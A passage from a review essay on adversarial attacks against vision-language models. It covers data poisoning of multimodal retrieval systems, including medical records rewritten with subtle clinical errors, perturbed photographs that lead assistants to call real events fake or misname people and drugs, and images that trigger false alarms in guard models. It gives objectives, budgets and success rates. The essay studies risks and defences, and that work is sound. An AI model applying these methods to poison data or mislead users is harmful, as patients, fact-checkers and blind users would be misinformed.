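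| Attack | Attacker's access | Pairs added | Correct answers | Attacker's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 | 59.2% | – |
| Targeted | none | 1 per question | 41.6% | 22.4% |
| Targeted | search encoder | 1 per question | 11.2% | 56.8% |
| Untargeted | search encoder | 5 in total | 8.8% | – |
| Untargeted | whole system | 1 in total | 9.6% | – |

When the attacker had access to the search encoder, the targeted and untargeted attacks reduced accuracy by similar amounts, but the untargeted attack needed 5 pairs and the targeted one needed 125. Having a model first check whether each search result was relevant did not reliably help. With this check, the success rate of the targeted attack without any access rose from 22.4% to as much as 40.0%, probably because the attacker had written the false pair to suit the question.

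Ha and colleagues use "untargeted" slightly loosely. In the version with one pair, the attacker optimises the image so that the model answers "sorry", and an attack that forces a word chosen beforehand would normally count as targeted. They call it untargeted because it affects every question, and they measure it by lost accuracy.

Targeted attacks also transferred better than untargeted ones, the reverse of the usual pattern. Targeted pairs made for one search encoder still worked on others, while the untargeted images lost much of their effect. A likely reason is that any encoder can match a false picture of a white dress to a question about the dress, whereas the untargeted images start as random noise and depend on the quirks of a single encoder.

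### Known questions and unknown patients

Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoned-MRAG*, reached much higher targeted success rates by assuming that the attacker knows the user's exact picture and question. They added five image-text pairs for each of 50 questions to a collection of 481,782 pairs. In the dirty-label version, each added pair combines the user's own picture with a false text, and eight models gave the attacker's answer 98% of the time on average. In the clean-label version, the attacker generates a picture that fits the false text and perturbs it until its embedding resembles that of the user's picture, much as in Shadowcast. This worked 90% of the time, with a perturbation budget of 32/255, four times Shadowcast's. *Hidden in the Metadata* (2026) reports success rates of up to 91% from changing only the metadata attached to images.

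An attacker can rarely know what questions a hospital will ask in the future. *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) therefore presents M3Att, an attack designed for unknown patients. Medical images of one type look alike, so their embeddings form groups. The attacker finds 40 such groups and perturbs one image for each until its embedding lies near the group's centre, where it should be close to the embeddings of many future patients' images. The poisoned entries made up less than 1% of the collection.

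The false information is in the accompanying reports. Models tended to reject or correct blatant medical errors, so Yang and colleagues had GPT-5 rewrite the reports with errors that stayed within the range of real clinical uncertainty. The rewrites changed how severe a condition seemed, substituted a diagnosis that can look similar on a scan, or altered the urgency of the recommended follow-up. These reports are closer to Shadowcast's misleading accounts than to its false names, since a report can describe a real finding and still lead to the wrong decision.

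M3Att falls between a targeted and an untargeted attack. Each planted report contains a chosen falsehood, but the attacker can't choose the answer for a given patient, and Yang and colleagues measure success by how much performance drops. Across five models and five datasets, performance fell by 8.78% on average. This drop is modest partly because the search often returned a genuine report. The next table covers only cases where the search returned a poisoned report, on a scale where 0% means guessing and 100% means every answer is right.

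| Task and model | Clean collection, all cases | Poisoned report returned |
|---|---|---|
| True-or-false questions on chest X-rays, GPT-4o | 89.6% | 61.5% |
| True-or-false questions on chest X-rays, GPT-5 | 93.9% | 87.4% |
| Classifying colorectal tissue, GPT-4o | 93.3% | 0.0% |
| Classifying colorectal tissue, GPT-5 | 92.0% | 0.0% |

The comparison is rough because the cases in the last column may have been harder than average even without the attack. It still suggests that GPT-5 relied less than GPT-4o on false X-ray reports, and that neither model could classify the tissue images when given a false report.

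### Defences against poisoned data

Most of the filters that researchers tested look for unusual entries or mismatched images and text. Clean-label poison is designed to have neither fault. Jian and Yang tried three filters that search for unusual images. The best one caught 12.9% of the poisoned images when it flagged 10% of the data, barely more than the 10% that random selection would catch. The other two caught about 1% or less.

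Ha and colleagues found that a check for mismatched images and captions detected none of their poisoned pairs. A detector that looked for odd text or signs of image perturbation caught 7% to 10% of the targeted pairs and 3% to 4% of the untargeted ones. They had set it to wrongly flag 5% of clean entries, so it flagged untargeted poison no more often than clean entries. Yang and colleagues used filters to remove mismatched pairs and unusual or suspiciously similar images and reports, but the search still returned poisoned entries about as often as before.

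In Jian and Yang's tests, altering the images weakened some attacks more than others. With more poisoned data, JPEG compression kept the car-colour attack weak, but the Trump and traffic-light attacks still worked. After cropping and resizing, the Trump attack reached about 90% with 3% poisoned data.

Liu, Yuan and colleagues found that removing duplicates weakened the dirty-label attack, which adds the same picture several times, but had no effect on the clean-label attack. Paraphrasing and purification, which tries to remove perturbations from images, weakened the clean-label attack but had little effect on the dirty-label one. Purification also took a lot of computing time. Changing how the system searches images and text made both attacks less successful, but it also made the system less useful for ordinary questions.

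## From a false description to a misinformed person

A false answer does harm only when someone believes it or acts on it. First, an altered photograph has to circulate, still work after a platform resizes and compresses it, and reach a model it can fool. A user also has to ask a question whose answer depends on the picture. Researchers have measured the false answers in some detail and the other steps only in part, but they have hardly measured whether people believe the answers.

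### From upload to question

In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) altered photographs using open CLIP encoders and gave them to commercial assistants. The attacks also worked on the version of xAI's assistant Grok that answers questions on the social network X. A screenshot of any altered image in the paper misled reverse image search, which looks for a picture's copies and sources online. These results suggest that the perturbations survive ordinary handling, but they don't measure how often the attacks succeed.

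Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, measured how ordinary image processing affects an attack on a moderation model. JPEG compression lowered the attack's success rate from 78.4% to 71.2%, and smoothing lowered it to 61.4%. Neither team followed an image through repeated sharing, in which several platforms may crop and compress it in turn. Zhang and colleagues point out that an attacker can reduce this uncertainty by testing an image from a private account before posting it. Platforms could clean images deliberately, but *VALD* (2026) notes that defences against misleading images have received comparatively little attention.

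People ask assistants to check posts. Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2026), in *@Grok Is This True?*, counted more than 1.5 million English-language fact-checking requests to the assistants Grok and Perplexity on X between February and September 2025. Few such requests seem to be about pictures. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected 47,899 requests to Grok from January and February 2026. Of those with an answer, 89.8% disputed a factual claim and only 5% asked whether an image or video was authentic.

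The 5% figure may be too low, because Wack and Warren searched for phrases such as "is this true" and "is this correct". A user who asked "is this real?" or "who is this?" would not be in the sample. A picture can also affect the answer to a question about a factual claim. The sample was a tenth of the matching requests, so even 5% would mean roughly 24,000 requests about images or videos in two months.

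However, each answer may have few readers. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) studied 169,137 posts that called on Grok and found that 76.8% of the users had done so only once. According to Wack and Warren's account of the study, Grok's answers often reached small audiences.

### Asking an assistant what a picture shows

Zhang and colleagues took eight photographs of well-documented events, including the Apollo 11 moon landing and the attacks of 11 September 2001. They altered each photograph until its embedding was close to that of the text "fake news", then asked each of six models five times whether it was authentic. In a separate test, they made 90 images by altering photographs of ten public figures so that each resembled the other nine in turn, then asked four models to name the person. Both tests used a perturbation budget of 8/255.

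| Model | Historical photographs called fake | Attacker's chosen person named | Correct person not named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.2 | 97.5% | 54.4% | 95.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.5% | 35.6% | 95.6% |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 47.5% | 48.9% | 87.8% |
| Gemini | 100% | 22.2% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 67.5% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 37.5% | – | – |

The Gemini row combines results from two versions, Gemini 3 Pro Image Preview for the historical photographs and Gemini 3.1 Pro for the people. The second test excludes GPT-5.4 and Claude because they refuse to identify people in images.

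The results for historical photographs are hard to interpret because a model that notices the noise could correctly call an altered photograph fake without having been steered towards "fake news". In another test by Zhang and colleagues, all three assistants could tell an altered picture from the original by its visible noise. Altering the historical photographs towards a neutral text, with the same budget, would show how much of the effect comes from the chosen target. The results also lack a rate for unaltered photographs.

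The distinction may not matter to a user. Someone who asks whether the moon landing photograph is real and gets the answer "fake" will probably take it as a statement about the landing, whatever caused the answer.

Some of the most dangerous examples concern medicine. Roaccutane is an acne drug that can cause severe birth defects. Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of its packaging to resemble a prenatal supplement and asked whether the drug was safe during pregnancy. Five models said yes in all five attempts, and only Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the drug and gave a warning. The attack needed a perturbation budget of 32/255 because the printed name on the box helped the models recognise the drug. The example covers a single pair of products that the researchers chose by hand.

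An attacker with complete control over what an assistant perceives still can't make it say just anything. The model answers accurately about the picture it perceives, and it may have other information. For example, no picture would lead an assistant with access to current news to answer "Elon Musk" when a user asks who died today. Zhang and colleagues got around this limit by also writing the question. They altered a headline about the death of an unnamed billionaire so that Grok would perceive it as a photograph of Musk, then asked, "who is it?" Grok correctly named the man in the picture it perceived, but anyone reading the headline would take the answer to mean that Musk had died.

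Text can also defeat the attack. When Zhang and colleagues altered only the photograph in a screenshot of a news article, the attack failed on every model. Altering the whole screenshot worked much better. For one article, five of six models named Musk every time, although the headline named someone else. But in a similar test, asking what the article said about the person led to the correct name.

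### Fact-checkers and moderation systems

A dedicated fact-checking system compares a claim with evidence it finds, and most published attacks on these systems change the claim's wording or the evidence. The survey *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking* (2025) includes many results for reworded text claims. *DECEIVE-AFC* (2026) rewords claims to mislead fact-checkers that search the web, and succeeded in 36.6% of cases against the model used to develop the attack.

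*Drifting Away from Truth* (2025) tested systems that check images together with text. Planting misleading material among the evidence lowered GPT-4o-mini's accuracy from 83.3% to 64.4% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's from 88.3% to 72.4%. The systems increasingly mistook real items for fake ones. The attack didn't require altering any pixels. The test with "fake news" as the target is closer to a pixel attack on a fact-checker, but it used general assistants and pictures without a disputed caption.

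An attack on the picture may have little effect on a detector that relies mainly on text. *MM-FusionNet* (2025) presents a fake-news detector with an F1 score of 0.938 (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and balances missed fakes against false alarms). Without any image, it scored 0.919. An untargeted attack that only removed the image's content might therefore lower its F1 score by about 0.02. A targeted attack could do more damage, because false visual evidence may mislead the detector more than missing evidence would.

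This reliance on text partly reflects the test data. Papadopoulos, Koutlis and colleagues (2023), in *VERITE*, examined 200 items from COSMOS, a common benchmark, and found that in 41% the picture was only loosely related to the false claim. Text-only methods had beaten methods using both text and images on that benchmark. Another benchmark favoured detectors that rely on the image. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Modality Bias*, warn that training on data biased towards text or images can leave a detector vulnerable to attacks on the one kind of input it uses.

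The evidence on pixel changes is clearer for content moderation. Many services run a separate model, often called a guard model, that blocks unsafe requests before they reach the assistant. Shi and colleagues altered harmless photographs so that these models would raise false alarms. An attacker could post such images online, and guard models would then block people's ordinary requests that included them.

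The attacker doesn't know what those people will ask, so Shi and colleagues moved each image towards many unsafe pictures instead of one. If $z_1,\ldots,z_N$ are the embeddings of the unsafe pictures and $f$ is the guard model's vision encoder, this part of the objective is to minimise

$$L=-\log\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}e^{\cos(f(x+\delta),\,z_j)/\tau}\right).$$

The exponential gives most weight to the unsafe pictures that are already closest, and a smaller $\tau$ increases their share. A second part of the objective makes the word "unsafe" more probable for a set of sample questions. The attack's success rate on one guard model rose from 38% with one unsafe picture to 85% with 100, which supports the idea that matching a single picture ties the attack too closely to that picture's details.

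At a perturbation limit of 16/255, the attack caused false alarms for 76% to 86% of realistic requests across four open guard models. Shi and colleagues could also choose the category of the false alarm. They made one model label harmless pictures as violent crime in 80.6% of cases and as sex-related crime in 79.8%. The usual gap between targeted and untargeted attacks almost disappears here, partly because even the untargeted attack aimed for a fixed verdict, "unsafe".

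The attack depends on white-box access. Images made for one guard model succeeded on the others in less than 4% of cases, so we can infer little from these results about closed moderation services. However, Zhang and colleagues found that altered images could pass commercial content filters. A false alarm could lead a service to remove a genuine news photograph or attach a false accusation to it, although the alarm itself isn't misinformation.

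### Image descriptions for blind users

A blind user who relies on a model's description often can't compare it with the picture, as a sighted user can, so even a visible perturbation may work. The attacker could therefore use a stronger perturbation, although sighted people who see the same post might notice it.

*CaptionFool* (Parekh, 2026) made image-captioning models produce the attacker's chosen caption in 94% to 96% of cases by changing 7 of a picture's 577 patches. The same changes worked on different pictures. The paper tested only the models and did not study how blind people use the captions.

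The attacker also has to control the picture. When a blind person photographs a medicine box at home, an attacker has no chance to perturb the file. The risk is greater for pictures that other people supply, such as in social media posts, news stories and online shops. A caption or product name may contradict the false description, but an attacker who wrote the post can repeat the lie in the text.

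### Whether readers believe the answer

Renault and colleagues measured people's beliefs directly, though their study didn't include an attack. In a preregistered experiment with 1,592 people in the United States, fact-checks written by language models changed the accuracy of participants' beliefs by about as much as professional fact-checks had in earlier studies. Participants' responses differed by political party when they knew that Grok had written the fact-check, but not when they knew that Perplexity had.

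This is good evidence that people take assistants' verdicts seriously, but it doesn't show that they would believe a false verdict as readily as a true one. A true verdict may fit other things the reader knows. A false description could also have less effect when the reader can see the picture that contradicts it.

Readers often have little to check. Wack and Warren found that only 30.4% of Grok's answers named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches. The same perturbation can also corrupt the results of a reverse image search, which a careful user might try. Google's search returned results about Elon Musk for an altered photograph of Donald Trump.

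An attack that makes a genuine photograph look fake may be especially hard to correct. Wack and Warren cite a meta-analysis of 67 experimental articles that found people were worse at recognising true news than false news. They also point out that Community Notes, X's system for user-written corrections, can't display a note confirming that a post is accurate. A contributor could instead write a note on Grok's false answer, but notes on replies are rare. Of 5,384 replies that users had asked Grok to check, only one had a displayed note.

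### One chosen falsehood or scattered errors

A targeted attack seems better suited to spreading a rumour than an untargeted one. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) gives an example in which an open model describes an ambulance when shown a picture of a military tank. If the attack works reliably, everyone who asks about the picture gets the same false description, and each answer appears to confirm the others.

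Suppose a targeted attack makes 40% of answers repeat one falsehood, while an untargeted attack makes 90% of answers wrong, split evenly among ten different errors. Each of those errors would appear in only 9% of answers. The untargeted attack would misinform more people in total, but it would be less than a quarter as effective at spreading any one falsehood.

Real targeted attacks are less consistent than this advantage requires. Claude answered five times about each of the eight historical photographs and called them fake in 15 of the 40 answers. Those 15 answers covered at least seven of the photographs, so Claude must have contradicted itself on at least five. Two users who asked about the same photograph could easily receive opposite verdicts.

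It is also uncertain whether the scattered errors from untargeted attacks are easier to notice than targeted ones. A sighted user can easily see that a photograph of a bird does not show a person in a boat, but may notice a targeted error too. When Zhang and colleagues altered a picture of worn-out shoes so that Grok would take them for Nike Air Jordans, Grok recommended the shoes and mentioned their Air Jordan styling, which could have alerted a shopper who saw no such brand. A short answer can leave out such clues. How noticeable an error is therefore seems to depend more on its content and the length of the answer than on whether the attack is targeted.

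An untargeted effect is enough to stop a tool from verifying who is in a picture. The four models failed to name the correct public figure in 84% to 96% of cases, and three search engines returned only generic results for an altered photograph of the serial killer Ted Bundy. Users who relied on these failed checks would get no help. All of these images came from targeted attacks, so an attack designed only to hide the person's identity might do even better. But a failed check misinforms users only if they trust a wrong answer or believe the original claim because nothing contradicted it.

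### A calculation with assumed figures

Multiplying the shares in this table shows where an attack loses most of its potential victims. Each share applies to what remains after the previous step, and all the figures are assumed.

| Step | Assumed figure | People remaining |
|---|---|---|
| People see a post with an altered picture | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| The perturbation survives the platform's processing | 80% | 800,000 |
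| Viewers read an assistant's answer about the post | 0.5% | 4,000 |
| The answer depends on the picture | 50% | 2,000 |
| The answer is false | 60% | 1,200 |
| Readers believe it | 30% | 360 |

The result is an average over many such posts, since any single perturbation either survives the platform's processing or doesn't. The total is limited mainly by how few viewers read an assistant's answer. An attack that always survived processing and always produced a false answer would raise the total only from 360 to 750. If 5% of viewers read an answer instead of 0.5%, the same attack would bring the total to 3,600.

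The attack's own success rate matters much more if a service describes every picture automatically. Suppose, again using assumed figures, that 1,000 blind users receive such descriptions, with the same 80% survival and 60% error rates, and that 70% believe what they hear because they can't check the image. The attack would misinform 336 people, almost as many as the post with a million viewers.

Automated notes could also spread a false description to more people. Human Progress' *LLMs Show Promising Capabilities for Fact Checking on Social Media* describes a three-month field test on X of a system that reads posts, including their images and videos, and writes Community Notes. If an altered picture misled such a system and other users approved its note, the false note could be shown to everyone who saw the post.

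### Incidents outside the laboratory

There seems to be no documented case, outside experiments, of anyone using a perturbed picture to misinform the public through an assistant. Zhang and colleagues (2026) still discuss such attacks as something that might start to appear. They reported their findings to xAI in February 2026 and received no response.

Real incidents show the conditions such an attack would need. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes X users asking Grok to check claims during a flood of recycled war pictures and AI-generated footage. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content spread far more widely in the 2026 conflict that began with the U.S.–Israeli attack on Iran. These cases involve ordinary false content and unreliable checking, and are not evidence of adversarial perturbations.

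The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that no attack has occurred. Assistants make mistakes without interference, and professional fact-checkers often disagree. Wack and Warren report later results from Renault and colleagues in which Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker on 57.9% of 188 posts, while fact-checkers agreed with each other on 59.3%. An isolated false answer caused by an attack would look much like an ordinary error unless someone compared the image with its original.

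### Cheaper ways to mislead

Someone who wants to spread a falsehood can put a false caption on a real photograph. Papadopoulos and colleagues give the example of a 2015 picture of a music festival's grounds covered in rubbish, which a caption claimed was taken in June 2022 after a speech by the climate activist Greta Thunberg. *Fact or Fake?* (2026) notes that misinformation often combines a false story with a genuine or generated image. These methods need no surrogate model and reach everyone who sees the post.

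Under the figures assumed above, the altered picture would misinform 360 people, while the caption would misinform 1,000 if it convinced just 0.1% of a million viewers. The attacker could also use both, but the perturbation would have to misinform enough additional people to justify the extra work.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an assistant's answer has an authority that an anonymous post lacks. Readers may discount a stranger's claim that a photograph is fake but accept the same claim from a tool they use to check what strangers say. The attack also doesn't require many resources for someone with the right skills, since Zhang and colleagues used standard methods and public encoders. It can also defeat the check that might have exposed a false caption.

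The reply is plausible, and the experiment on belief supports part of it, but it doesn't show that an attacker always has reason to alter pixels. An attacker who wants an assistant's endorsement can often reword the claim or plant false evidence instead. Altering pixels helps most when the answer depends mainly on the picture, as when a user asks who someone is or what a medicine is. To test how much the assistant's authority adds, researchers could show people the same falsehood either as a stranger's caption or as an assistant's answer about an altered picture, and compare how many believe it.
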